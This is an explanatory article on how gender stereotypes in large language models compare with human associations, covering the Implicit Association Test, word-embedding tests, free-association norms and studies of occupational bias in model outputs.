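# Gender stereotypes in large language models compared with human associations

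## What gender stereotypes are, and what it means for a language model to have them

A gender stereotype is a widely shared belief or association that ties a trait, job or activity to women or to men. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, and they reproduce many of these associations. Both people and models link "feminine" with "compassionate" and "masculine" with "forceful" more strongly than the opposite pairings, but the strength of their stereotypes differs. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) compared people with three earlier models: Mistral, from the French company of that name; Haiku, a small model from Anthropic; and Meta's Llama 3. People showed the strongest gender stereotypes overall and Mistral the weakest. People's stereotypes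 about women and about men were almost equally strong, while Mistral and Haiku had stronger stereotypes about women and Llama 3 had stronger stereotypes about men.

Psychologists sort most of the traits in gender stereotypes into two groups. People associate communal traits, which involve attention to others (warm, compassionate, sympathetic), with women, and agentic traits, which involve taking charge (assertive, forceful, self-reliant), with men. Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, trace this division to social roles, since women have long done most of the caring work, at home and in paid jobs, and observers infer people's traits from the work they do. These beliefs are descriptive, such as "women are gentle", but stereotypes can also be prescriptive, such as "women should be gentle". *Linda's Cars versus Dominik's Dolls*, a study of trainee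 educators, applies this distinction to children's play.

The content of gender stereotypes depends on when people are asked and who is judging, so any "human association" that a model might match belongs to particular people at a particular time. In *Gender stereotypes have changed*, Eagly, Nater and colleagues (2020) pooled 16 nationally representative US polls of 30,093 adults, taken between 1946 and 2018. Women's perceived advantage in communal traits grew over that period and men's perceived advantage in agentic traits did not change, while more respondents thought the sexes equally competent. Hentschel and her co-authors surveyed 628 Americans and found that men generally described women as less agentic than men. Women described women as less assertive than men but equally independent and capable of leading.

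### Knowing, endorsing and acting

With explicit measures, researchers ask people directly for a judgement, for instance in a questionnaire on how assertive women are. With implicit measures, they infer an association from people's behaviour on an indirect task. The best-known implicit measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times how fast people sort words. Implicit associations are not necessarily unconscious. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022), participants predicted their own scores on five gender IATs with high accuracy, more than general knowledge of the culture could explain.

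A person can know a stereotype and reject it. In *The cost of social influence*, Cunningham, Hutchison and colleagues (2023) measured knowledge and endorsement of stereotypes separately. They asked respondents who most people think would be better at each of 34 school subjects and jobs, and then who they themselves thought would be better. A score of +1 meant the stereotypical answer every time, and 0 meant no lean either way. The 69 Scottish pupils in the first experiment, aged 13 to 17, scored far higher on knowledge than on endorsement. For stereotypically masculine subjects and jobs, endorsement averaged 0.51 among boys and 0.07 among girls.

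The same pupils also took a quiz with questions too hard for them, in which a photograph of a man marked one wrong answer and a photograph of a woman marked another. The boys tended to copy the man whatever the topic, and the girls showed no reliable pattern. Neither group followed the stereotypes they knew, which would have meant copying the man on questions about machines and the woman on questions about care. The 265 adults in the second experiment did copy according to the stereotypes. Knowing a stereotype is therefore a poor predictor of behaviour, at least in teenagers, though a sample of 69 from one school could easily miss a modest effect.

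Of the three, knowledge is the easiest to test, because a question such as "who usually does this job in Kenya?" has an answer that a researcher can check. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) put such questions to 695 people in four countries and to eight models, including GPT-5.1. The models' answers broadly followed those of the people. A model's predictions about a group can also be exaggerated. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied social groups in general, had two models first answer in the role of a group member and then predict how the group would answer. In most domains, a classifier could tell the groups apart from the in-role answers only about as well as chance. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time in several domains when it used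 GPT-4o mini's predictions, which separated the groups far more than real groups of people differ.

Researchers can also observe a model's behaviour, for example by asking it for a film script about a cook without specifying the cook's gender. Kazemi and co-authors did this as well as questioning the models directly. When asked who cooks, the models put the male share at 16 per cent, but in their scripts it was 79 per cent.

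It is hard to tell whether a language model endorses a stereotype. A model will complete a sentence that begins "I think", but its training has shaped the completion, and nobody has an independent way to check whether the sentence reflects a conviction. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) puts a model's "beliefs" in quotation marks, and gives the example of a model that rejects the suggestion that men are better leaders but still favors male candidates for leadership posts. Kazemi and colleagues use "explicit" and "implicit" only as names for two ways of eliciting an answer, and claim no parallel with the human mind. This caution seems right, because a chatbot's even-handed reply to a question about gender is good evidence of how it will answer similar questions, but weak evidence of what it will write when nobody mentions gender.

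### How a model comes by its associations

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually followed would get a higher probability next time, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. If "she" follows mentions of nurses more often than "he" does, the model predicts better by giving "she" a higher probability, even if no sentence in the text states that nurses are women.

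A language model represents each word as a word vector, which is a list of numbers. Words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, and researchers can compute how similar two vectors are. On a common scale, 1 means that the vectors point the same way and 0 means that they have nothing in common. If "nurse" scored 0.5 with "woman" and 0.3 with "man", the difference of 0.2 would be a gender association, measured without asking the model any questions. Researchers call bias in the vectors intrinsic and bias in the model's work on a task extrinsic. Abramski and colleagues note that measures of the two do not always correlate.

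Training on prediction alone produces a base model, which can only continue a text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) follows one of the OLMo 3 models through this process, which is possible because the Allen Institute for AI publishes them at every stage. The model first learns from about 2.1 million example instructions and answers, then from pairs of answers in which one is preferable, and finally from tasks whose results a program can check. At each stage, the researchers had it write about workers in 15 jobs, using prompts that did not state the workers' gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high as in the base model after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. For a job that the base model split evenly, the increase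 after the third stage means about 76 per cent women. Post-training raised the number of women across the board, but stereotyped differences between jobs remained, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women.

### Effect size and correlation

An effect size expresses how large a difference is on a standard scale. A common one, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. In *Endorsement of gender stereotypes in gender diverse and cisgender adolescents*, 621 adolescents and parents averaged 3.071 on a five-point scale with 3 as the neutral midpoint, and the standard deviation was 0.162. Dividing the difference of 0.071 by 0.162 gives a *d* of 0.44, which is close to medium by the usual rules of thumb. The *d* is this large only because the scores hardly varied. The average was a tiny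 distance from neutral, and every group tended to answer "both men and women".

Statistical significance is separate from effect size. A difference is significant when chance could not plausibly have produced it. The *d* of 0.44 was significant with 621 participants, but would have fallen short of the usual threshold with 16. With a language model, a researcher can make almost any difference significant by running a prompt thousands of times.

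Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 to +1. Suppose people estimate the male share of three jobs at 20, 50 and 80 per cent, and the shares in a model's stories are 10, 25 and 40 per cent. The correlation is +1 because the model's figure is always half the human one, even though the model shows far fewer men in every job. A high correlation therefore means that the model's figures follow the same pattern across jobs as people's, but they may still be much higher or lower.

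### Three yardsticks

To judge whether a model is biased, researchers need a baseline, and they use three: what people associate with a job, who does the job according to official statistics, and neutrality, meaning no difference by gender. *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Bas, 2024) uses all three, with people's ratings of 404 occupations, US labour statistics for 316, and an even split.

As an invented example, suppose people rate the job of lawyer 5.2 on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), and men make up 58 per cent of actual lawyers. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) converts such ratings to percentages by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, which here gives 70 per cent male. If 70 per cent of a model's fictional lawyers are men, the model matches the human association exactly, but it overstates the real share by 12 percentage points and is 20 points from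 neutral. At 58 per cent, it would match the workforce but would be neither neutral nor in line with the ratings. At 50 per cent, it would be neutral but match neither the ratings nor the workforce.

The ten models that Chen and colleagues tested often portrayed lawyers as mostly women, which matches none of the three yardsticks. Across 106 jobs, though, they ranked occupations from most female to most male much as people's ratings do. Converting ratings to percentages is also somewhat questionable, since a person who calls a job rather masculine has not estimated that 70 per cent of its workers are men.

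Some researchers use official statistics instead of people's beliefs to define stereotypes. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) labels a job "female-stereotype" if women hold at least 60 per cent of the posts. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), which includes pictures from the image generator Midjourney, counts a picture as stereotype-congruent if the person's gender matches the majority of the workforce. This may make little difference in the United States, where Kazemi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between survey answers and labour statistics across 12 occupations, though with only 30 respondents. In India the correlation was 0.42. The mismatch was mainly in informal work, where official surveys are known to under-count women, so the statistics may be less reliable than the survey answers there.

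The choice of yardstick can change the conclusion. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) concluded that models follow people's beliefs about jobs more closely than the real workforce, and Chen's team found the same for the ranking of jobs. Bas found that five OpenAI models were closer to the labour statistics. These results need not conflict, because Bas used a different measure. Bas forced each model to answer "male" or "female" and compared the probabilities of the two words with each yardstick, so the result depended on the size of the probabilities as well as the ranking of jobs. The human ratings in that comparison were also from 2003, while the labour statistics were from 2023.

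None of this settles which standard a model should meet. Gadhia and colleagues use labour statistics as a reference point but do not call them a target. Kazemi's team point out that a model tuned to local opinion reproduces patterns that the population may be trying to change. Tuning a model for balance, however, imposes its developers' values.

### Convergence and divergence

When a model is compared with people, it converges with them if its association runs in the same direction as theirs and is similar in strength. It diverges if its association is clearly weaker or stronger, absent, or reversed. Suppose people associate "compassionate" with women with an effect size of 0.6. A model that scores 0.5 on the same test converges. Models that score 0.2 and 1.2 diverge because their associations are clearly weaker and stronger, although the direction is the same. A model that scores 0 has no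 association, and one that scores −0.4 associates "compassionate" with men.

Mistral's overall result is an example of the weaker kind. Haiku shows a reversal, linking "courageous", a stereotypically male trait, much more with "female" than with "male". One set of outputs can contain several forms. In the scripts that Kazemi's team collected, the male share was higher than in the human survey for 19 of 22 roles. This shift strengthens the association for roles that people already assign to men, but for cooks it turned a female association into a male one.

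It is hardest to show that a model has no stereotype. A small test can miss a real difference. A model can also average zero by writing equal numbers of male and female protagonists, or by writing scripts with no identifiable protagonist, which Kazemi and colleagues also scored as zero.

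## How gender associations are measured in people

Researchers who compare language models with people get their human data mainly from response times on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), free associations, ratings and opinion polls. The IAT has produced by far the largest samples. Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced it in 1998, and more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles have used it.

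### The gender-career IAT, block by block

Names and words appear on the screen one at a time, and the participant sorts each into one of four categories by pressing the correct key, left or right, as quickly as possible. The categories are male names (Ben), female names (Rebecca), career words (management) and family words (children). The table applies the standard sequence of seven blocks to these categories. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003) set out that sequence in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* for a test about the 2000 US presidential election.

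| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | male names | female names |
| 2 | 20 | career words | family words |
| 3 | 20 | male names, career words | female names, family words |
| 4 | 40 | male names, career words | female names, family words |
| 5 | 20 | female names | male names |
| 6 | 20 | female names, career words | male names, family words |
| 7 | 40 | female names, career words | male names, family words |

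In blocks 1, 2 and 5, participants only learn the keys. In blocks 3 and 4, names and words alternate and the keys follow the stereotype, so "Ben" and "management" both go left. In blocks 6 and 7, the names switch sides, so "Ben" shares a key with "children". The computer times each response from the moment the name or word appears. A participant who links men with careers finds it easier to use one key for both, and sorts faster. In the website version, participants who press the wrong key must press the right one before the test continues. The timer keeps running until they do, so mistakes count as slow responses.

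Half of the participants start with the stereotype-inconsistent pairing, because practice with one pairing makes the other harder. This order effect averages out over a large sample but not in any one person's score. In the gender-science IAT, which replaces career and family with science and liberal arts, block order correlated with the score at between 0.25 and 0.30, and people who began with the consistent pairing scored higher. Extra practice trials in block 5 or 6 reduce the effect.

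### The D score

Researchers turn the response times into a *D* score:

*D* = (mean time for the inconsistent pairing − mean time for the consistent pairing) ÷ standard deviation

They calculate this once for the short blocks (3 and 6) and once for the long blocks (4 and 7), then average the two results. Suppose a participant averages 850 milliseconds in block 3 and 970 in block 6, and the standard deviation of all 40 response times in those blocks is 300. The difference of 120 divided by 300 gives 0.40. In the long blocks, the averages are 780 and 870 milliseconds and the standard deviation of all 80 response times is 250, which gives 90 ÷ 250 = 0.36. The participant's *D* is the average of the two results, 0.38. A positive score means faster sorting when men share a key with careers, a negative score means the opposite, and zero means equal speed.

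*D* resembles Cohen's *d*, but it uses the standard deviation of both blocks together, so a large difference between the blocks also increases the denominator. When the two blocks have equal numbers of trials, *D* lies between −2 and 2.

Dividing by each participant's own standard deviation corrects for slowness. Someone who takes twice as long over everything has differences twice as large, but also a standard deviation twice as large, so *D* stays the same. Under the scoring methods used before 2003, slower people got more extreme scores. Averaged over four IATs, the correlation between score and average response time ranged from 0.16 to 0.30 with those methods and was close to zero with *D*. Researchers also discard any response that takes longer than ten seconds, and drop participants who answer more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, which is hardly enough time to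 read a word.

### What the large samples show

Most of the data come from Project Implicit, a website where anyone can take an IAT. It grew out of a site that opened at Yale in 1998. In an early analysis of its gender-career data, Chugh (2006) found an average *D* of 0.39 among 40,501 participants, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The average was about 1.1 standard deviations above zero, a large effect.

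On the timed test, women averaged 0.41 and men 0.34. With 29,380 women and 11,121 men, this small difference is highly significant. Gender accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in scores, and gender, ethnicity, age and political orientation together accounted for 2.3 per cent, so the association is common to most groups. Men scored slightly higher than women on a composite of questions about their own stereotypes, the reverse of the timed-test result.

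Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues, in *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, compared word vectors with a much larger set of gender-career tests taken between 2005 and 2021. They started with 1.43 million British and American adults and kept 802,070. Nearly all of those they removed had taken an IAT before, and experience with the test tends to lower scores.

Results from the gender-science IAT are similar. About 70 per cent of more than half a million participants in 34 countries found it easier to pair science with men and arts with women than the reverse, according to National Geographic's *Hidden beliefs in science stereotypes predict size of gender gap*, an article on a 2009 study by Brian Nosek and colleagues. In *Women’s Representation in Science Predicts National Gender-Science Stereotypes*, Miller, Eagly and Linn compared about 350,000 participants in 66 nations and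 found that both implicit and explicit stereotypes were weaker in countries where more women studied science after secondary school. General equality between the sexes predicts these stereotypes less well. They were often strong in Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway, where overall equality is high, according to Northwestern University's *Gender science stereotypes persist across the world* (2015).

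Economic development does not seem to weaken the gender-career association either. PsyPost's *Economic development strengthens gender stereotypes on career and family* describes Napp's study of 1.5 million people in 111 countries, which linked development to stronger stereotypes. In KMOP's *Gender Career Unconscious Bias in Greece* (2026), 1,145 participants averaged a *D* of 0.17, less than half of Chugh's figure. KMOP used a different platform and tested people 20 years later, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is specific to Greece.

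Both associations have weakened. Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji analysed 1.4 million tests from 2007 to 2018, and Charlesworth summarised the results for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The implicit gender-career stereotype fell by 13 per cent and the gender-science stereotype by 17 per cent. Self-reported stereotypes fell by 19 per cent for career and 14 per cent for science. The stereotypes weakened in nearly every demographic group and in more than 80 per cent of countries. At past rates, the implicit career stereotype would take at least 134 years to disappear and the science stereotype 37. These forecasts are much further apart than declines of 13 and 17 per cent would suggest, so they probably depend heavily on the statistical model used.

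Tang, Hehman and Chen (2024), in *The Temporal and Directional Relationship Between Group-Level Implicit and Explicit Gender Bias*, stop their analysis at 2016 because average self-reported stereotypes dropped by two standard deviations that year. A change in the format of the questions probably caused the drop.

All of these participants, except perhaps the Greek sample, chose to visit a website and take a test about bias. Greenwald and colleagues wrote in 2003 that such samples do not represent any definable population. Among their visitors in 2000 and 2001, 61 per cent were women, 60 per cent were under 24 and 80 per cent lived in the United States. About a third of the participants in the American data that Tang's team used were men. The "human score" on an IAT therefore comes from internet users who are disproportionately young, female and American, although the small differences between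 demographic groups suggest that a more balanced sample might not score very differently.

### The dispute over the IAT

Critics and defenders of the IAT agree that a single score is weak evidence about an individual. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) reports an average internal consistency of 0.80, meaning that different parts of the same test give similar results. But when people retake the test on another occasion, their two scores correlate at only 0.50 on average, across 58 studies.

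One IAT score only loosely predicts the same person's next score. In Chugh's figures, someone with a *D* of 0.75 is one standard deviation above the average of 0.39. If the gender-career IAT has the typical correlation of 0.50 between one test and the next, the best guess for this person's next score is 0.57, and about a third of such people would score below 0.26 or above 0.88. Averaging several tests gives a more reliable result, as it does with blood pressure readings. In one study, the average of eight IATs over two years had a reliability of 0.89, high enough to describe an individual.

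A second disagreement is about what a score of zero means. The claim that 70 per cent of people associate science with men depends on zero meaning no association. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the neutral point on the race IAT is about half a standard deviation above zero, so the usual scoring overstates the share of people with a bias by about 30 per cent. If the same were true of the gender tests, the averages would still be well above neutral, but many people with low positive scores would no longer count as holding the stereotype.

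Defenders of the usual zero point tested it with sets of three IATs, measuring, for example, how strongly people associate themselves with women, women with the arts, and themselves with the arts. According to their theory, the first two associations should correlate more strongly the further the group's average on the third is from zero, and not at all when that average is truly zero. Cvencek and colleagues checked this in 36 studies with 9,808 participants and found that the correlation disappeared at a *D* of −0.005, almost exactly where the scoring puts zero. This is good evidence for the usual zero point if one accepts the theory, but critics who doubt it have less reason to be persuaded.

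The most basic objection to the IAT is that nobody has established what it measures. *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (Replication Index, 2020), by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, argues that researchers use the test widely without evidence that it measures a distinct implicit attitude or predicts behaviour. Elsewhere, Replication Index points out that scores on the race IAT correlate highly with self-reports after a correction for measurement error, so the test may reveal only what people could report themselves.

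For gender and science, by contrast, Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji found that correcting for inconsistency within a session raised the correlation between the IAT and self-reports only from about 0.25 to 0.33. The IAT and self-reports overlap, but they do not seem to measure the same thing. The correction does not account for day-to-day variation, so the true overlap may be greater. Low agreement also does not show that the association is unconscious, since participants in the study by Rahmani Azad and colleagues could predict their own scores.

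The evidence for the IAT is weakest on predicting individual behaviour. A 2013 meta-analysis by Oswald and colleagues, on racial and ethnic discrimination, found that the IAT predicted behaviour poorly and no better than simple questions did. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied in 2015 that small effects can matter greatly to society. If a bias changes one hiring decision in 50, for example, nobody would notice it in a manager who hires five people, but over 10,000 decisions it affects 200 applicants. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on the small effect being real and consistent in direction.

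There is some evidence that implicit stereotypes about gender and science predict people's performance and attitudes. *What Is the Implicit Gender-Science Stereotype?* cites studies in which women with stronger implicit stereotypes did worse at mathematics and identified less with science. Among men, stronger stereotypes either predicted better results or had no predictive value. The stereotype may discourage women, but the same pattern would appear if women who enjoy science came to associate it less with men.

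The other reply to the critics is that scores are informative about groups and places. An average over many people is far steadier than a single score. With a standard deviation of 0.36, the average of 1,000 randomly chosen people would normally fall within about 0.02 of the true figure. Tang and colleagues note that group averages also agree better with self-reports and predict outcomes better than individual scores. In their American gender-science data, implicit and explicit averages for the same month correlated at 0.84. Some of that correlation must arise because both averages were falling.

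In the 34-country study, a country's average implicit gender-science stereotype also predicted how far its boys outperformed girls in science and mathematics at about age 14. Self-reports added nothing to the prediction. The abstract, reproduced in MindBlog's *Gender–science stereotypes predict national sex differences in science and math achievement* (2009), suggests that stereotypes and achievement gaps reinforce each other. The study cannot show which comes first, and 34 countries are a small sample, however many people took the test in each.

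Researchers disagree about why averages are steadier than individual scores. According to the "Bias of Crowds" model of Payne and colleagues, an individual's associations vary with the situation, and the average is stable because the inequalities around people are stable. Connor and Evers argue instead that each person has a stable association, which the test measures with a lot of noise, and that averaging cancels the noise. The 2021 review by Greenwald and colleagues supports this second view. The disagreement matters less for comparisons with language models than for psychology, because both accounts support using the human average as a benchmark. Poor reliability for individuals is not a serious obstacle to such comparisons, but a misplaced zero point or an unrepresentative sample would be, because averaging does not correct either problem.

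### Free associations

The Small World of Words is the largest collection of free associations in English. Volunteers recruited online see a cue word and type the first three words that come to mind. The standard dataset has 12,282 cues with 100 sets of responses for each. If 20 of the 100 people who see "dog" answer "cat", the link from "dog" to "cat" has a strength of 20. The method involves no timing and doesn't require anyone to choose categories in advance, so the data can reveal associations that the designer of an IAT would not have thought to test.

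Free associations count as an implicit measure because the task supplies no context and does not mention gender. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025) add in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* that these associations have been shown to correlate with stable implicit attitudes. However, participants are under less time pressure than on the IAT and can leave out a word that embarrasses them.

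Abramski's team gave the same cues to three language models and prepared the human data for comparison by merging plurals and spelling variants. This left 11,545 cues and about 3.1 million human responses. People left 9.1 per cent of the answers blank, more than any of the models did, and some of what they typed was not an association. One participant, for example, wrote that they had pressed enter by accident. To remove such responses from the network built from the data, the researchers dropped every link that only one person had made.

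A hundred people per cue is enough to identify the common associations but not to measure them precisely. If 20 per cent give a certain answer, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 28 per cent. The data pool answers from many people who each saw only a few of the cues, so they cannot show whether the people who link "nurse" with "woman" also link "engineer" with "man". They describe the associations that English speakers who volunteer for online word tasks tend to make.

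### Trait inventories and opinion polls

Many of the traits used in gender research come from the Bem Sex-Role Inventory, which the psychologist Sandra Bem published in 1974. It lists 60 traits: 20 feminine (including "compassionate"), 20 masculine (including "forceful") and 20 neutral. Bem chose the gendered traits by asking students in California how desirable each one was in American society for a woman or for a man. A trait counted as feminine if both male and female students considered it more desirable for women. The list therefore reflects prescriptive stereotypes from one place and time.

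In its original use, the inventory measures how feminine or masculine people consider themselves, rather than their stereotypes. They rate themselves on each trait from 1 (never or almost never true) to 7 (always or almost always true). Researchers who study stereotypes use the same traits but change the task, for example by asking about a typical woman or man. If a language model links "forceful" with men, this matches what Californian students in the early 1970s thought desirable in men, but it doesn't show whether people today hold the same belief.

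In the opinion polls that Eagly, Nater and colleagues pooled, interviewers asked whether traits such as "affectionate", "ambitious" and "intelligent" were truer of women, truer of men or equally true of both. The samples represented American adults, so these polls are the best guide to what Americans in general say they believe, but they do not cover other countries. They measure how many people hold a stereotype, not how strongly each person holds it. A rise in women's perceived advantage in communal traits may therefore mean only that fewer people answered "both".

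The wording of explicit questions also matters. Project Implicit asks people how strongly they associate science, or a career, with males or females. The American data that Tang's team analysed used a seven-point scale. Someone can answer "strongly male" just because most of the scientists they know are men. Northwestern University stresses that the website did not ask, in its questions or its timed test, whether men are more competent in science. A person can therefore believe that the sexes are equally competent and still associate science with men.

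Public opinion can also change differently from written language. Bhatia and Bhatia used machine learning to measure gender stereotypes in large collections of historical text, and found that they weakened over the 20th century. The decline was mainly in stereotypically feminine traits, and more in personality traits than in traits of appearance. The polls show the opposite trend for feminine traits, but they cover a period that only partly overlaps with the texts, and they measure people's answers to an interviewer rather than which words appear together in print. But language models learn from text, so a model could accurately reproduce the associations in its training data and still differ from what people tell a pollster.

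## Word vectors compared with human reaction times

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) applies the design of the IAT to word vectors (also called word embeddings). It uses the same kind of word lists but measures the similarity between vectors instead of people's reaction times. In a model that links men with careers, the vector for "John" is closer to "salary" than the vector for "Amy" is.

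### The formula and a worked example

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. Word vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

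The test uses two sets of target words and two sets of attribute words. In the gender-career version, the targets are male names and female names, and the attributes are career words and family words. Each name gets an association score:

association score = mean similarity to the career words − mean similarity to the family words

A positive score means that the name is closer to careers. The effect size compares the two sets of names:

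*d* = (mean score of male names − mean score of female names) ÷ standard deviation of all the names' scores

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Name | Mean similarity to career words | Mean similarity to family words | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Paul | 0.35 | 0.29 | +0.06 |
| Lisa | 0.38 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Amy | 0.25 | 0.39 | −0.14 |

The male names average 0.08 and the female names −0.08, a difference of 0.16. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.106, so *d* is 1.51. (This is the sample standard deviation, which *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies for the test.)

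A permutation test then estimates how likely such a difference is to arise by chance. It splits the names into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original. There are only six ways to split four names, so the result above could never be significant, but there are 12,870 ways to split a set of eight male and eight female names.

The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets of names separate, not how far apart they are. If every score in the table were a tenth as large, *d* would still be 1.51. If John and Paul both scored 0.08 and Lisa and Amy both scored −0.08, the difference between the averages would stay at 0.16 but *d* would rise to 1.73, the maximum for four names. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) makes the general point that the effect size is higher when the scores vary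 less within each set. It also proves that the test can report no bias in vectors that contain associations. For example, if maths words and arts words all lean towards male terms by the same amount, the subtraction leaves zero.

### The first results

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the test in 2017 in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, where they used it to look for ten known human associations in word vectors. They took ready-made vectors from GloVe, an algorithm that derives them from counts of which words occur near each other, in this case in 840 billion words of web text. They repeated the tests with vectors from word2vec, which trains a small neural network to predict words from their neighbours, in this case in about 100 billion words of Google News. Three of the ten tests concerned gender, and each used eight words per set.

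| Stereotypical association | People: *d* (participants) | GloVe: *d* | word2vec: *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with career, women with family | 0.72 (about 39,000) | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Men with maths, women with arts | 0.82 (about 28,000) | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Men with science, women with arts | 1.47 (91) | 1.24 | 1.24 |

All the gender results were significant and in the same direction as in people, but the evidence for the maths result was only moderately strong (*p* = 0.018 in GloVe and 0.027 in word2vec).

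The human and vector values of *d* are not on the same scale. The standard deviation reflects variation in people's responses in the human studies but variation between words in the WEAT, because a set of vectors is in effect one average over everybody who wrote the text. Caliskan and colleagues point out that nobody can recover the differences between those writers, who do not represent any one population. The WEAT's *d* also has a ceiling, which is 1.94 for eight names on each side. The career results are close to it, so the male and female names separated almost completely. The career values of 1.81 for the vectors and 0.72 for people do not mean that the stereotype is two and a half times as strong in the vectors, and the science result does not mean that the science stereotype is weaker in the vectors than in people.

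Some of the associations in the vectors accurately reflect who does which job. The same team scored 50 occupation words for closeness to female terms. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics for 2015.

One way around the problem of scale is to test whether people hold the stereotype more strongly where their language shows it more strongly. *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages* (Lewis and Lupyan, 2020) compared word vectors for each language with the gender-career IAT scores of 657,335 people in 39 countries. The correlation was 0.50 for vectors from film and television subtitles in 20 languages, and 0.48 for vectors from Wikipedia in 25. With so few languages, the true correlation for subtitles could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.77. The vectors did not reliably predict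 self-reported stereotypes.

A correlation of this kind cannot show whether people learn the stereotype from language, their language reflects a stereotype they already hold, or something else causes both. The evidence is firmer for single words in English. For 4,671 words that people had rated on a scale from male to female, Lewis and Lupyan found correlations of 0.63 and 0.59 between the ratings and the gender scores from the two sets of vectors.

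### Matching vectors to response times, word by word

Porshnev and colleagues made a more detailed comparison, using gender-career IAT results from 802,070 British and American adults. They paired the words that appear on the screen, such as "Ben", with category words, such as "career", and calculated people's average response time for each pair, separately for each country and for stereotype-consistent and stereotype-inconsistent blocks. Then they measured the distance between the same two words in a language model. If the model's associations resemble people's, people should respond faster to pairs whose words are closer together in the model.

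People also sort some words faster because the words are short or common. The researchers therefore began with a baseline that predicted response times from country, word frequency, and the number of letters and syllables. They then added the distances from one model at a time and checked whether the prediction improved. They measured improvement with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which favours a closer fit but penalises each extra variable, and treated an improvement of more than 3 as support for a model.

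The researchers tested 25 models from four families. N-gram models, the simplest, count how often two words occur close together. Count-vector models, which include GloVe, represent a word by how often it occurs with many other words. The third family was word2vec, and the fourth was 12 large language models (LLMs), nine of them Meta's Llama models and three from Mistral. The researchers varied the models' settings to produce 675 variants. For most of the older models, they changed the training text and the number of neighbouring words that counted as context. For the LLMs, they changed the distance formula and whether names had a capital letter.

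The table shows the strength of the correlations between distance and response time, ignoring whether they were positive or negative. The last column counts the variants that consistently improved on the baseline in both halves of a random split of the participants.

| Model family | Average correlation | Highest correlation | Largest BIC improvement | Consistent variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 0.46 | 0.66 | 27.5 | 36 of 72 |
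| word2vec | 0.21 | 0.60 | 28.4 | 106 of 360 |
| Count vectors | 0.22 | 0.54 | 19.6 | 49 of 183 |
| N-grams | 0.18 | 0.49 | 9.8 | 8 of 60 |

LLMs took nine of the top ten places when ranked by correlation, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 came first. Word2vec took nine of the top ten when ranked by BIC. The same Llama 2 model came second, but it was only one point behind, which is too small a difference to matter. The LLMs' distances probably overlap more with word length and frequency than word2vec's do, so they add less to a baseline that already includes both.

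The averages also somewhat overstate how well the LLMs compare with the older models. The researchers ran the older models with many settings, and weak variants, such as those with very short vectors or very little context, lower the older models' averages. The researchers could not create equivalent weak versions of the LLMs.

LLMs with 70 billion parameters fitted people's response times no better than those with 7 billion. The nine leading word2vec variants were all trained on a 200-million-word collection of British television subtitles. On average, models trained on the subtitles also did better than those trained on a web collection ten times as large. A 2024 conference version by Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues, which included only three LLMs, also found that they were no clear improvement on simpler models.

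### Correlations in the wrong direction

The direction of the correlations is a more serious problem for the LLMs than their ranking. In most of the older models, greater distance between two words went with slower responses, as predicted. In the LLMs and GloVe, greater distance went with faster responses. These vectors help predict how quickly people sort words, but in the opposite direction from what a shared stereotype would produce.

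Porshnev and colleagues concluded that post-training, which developers use partly to reduce bias, was not the main cause of the reversal, because GloVe has no post-training and shows the same reversal. An early abstract still suggested that the LLM results might reflect successful attempts to reduce bias. The abstract they published in 2026 leaves this out and reports only that the correlations often ran in the opposite direction.

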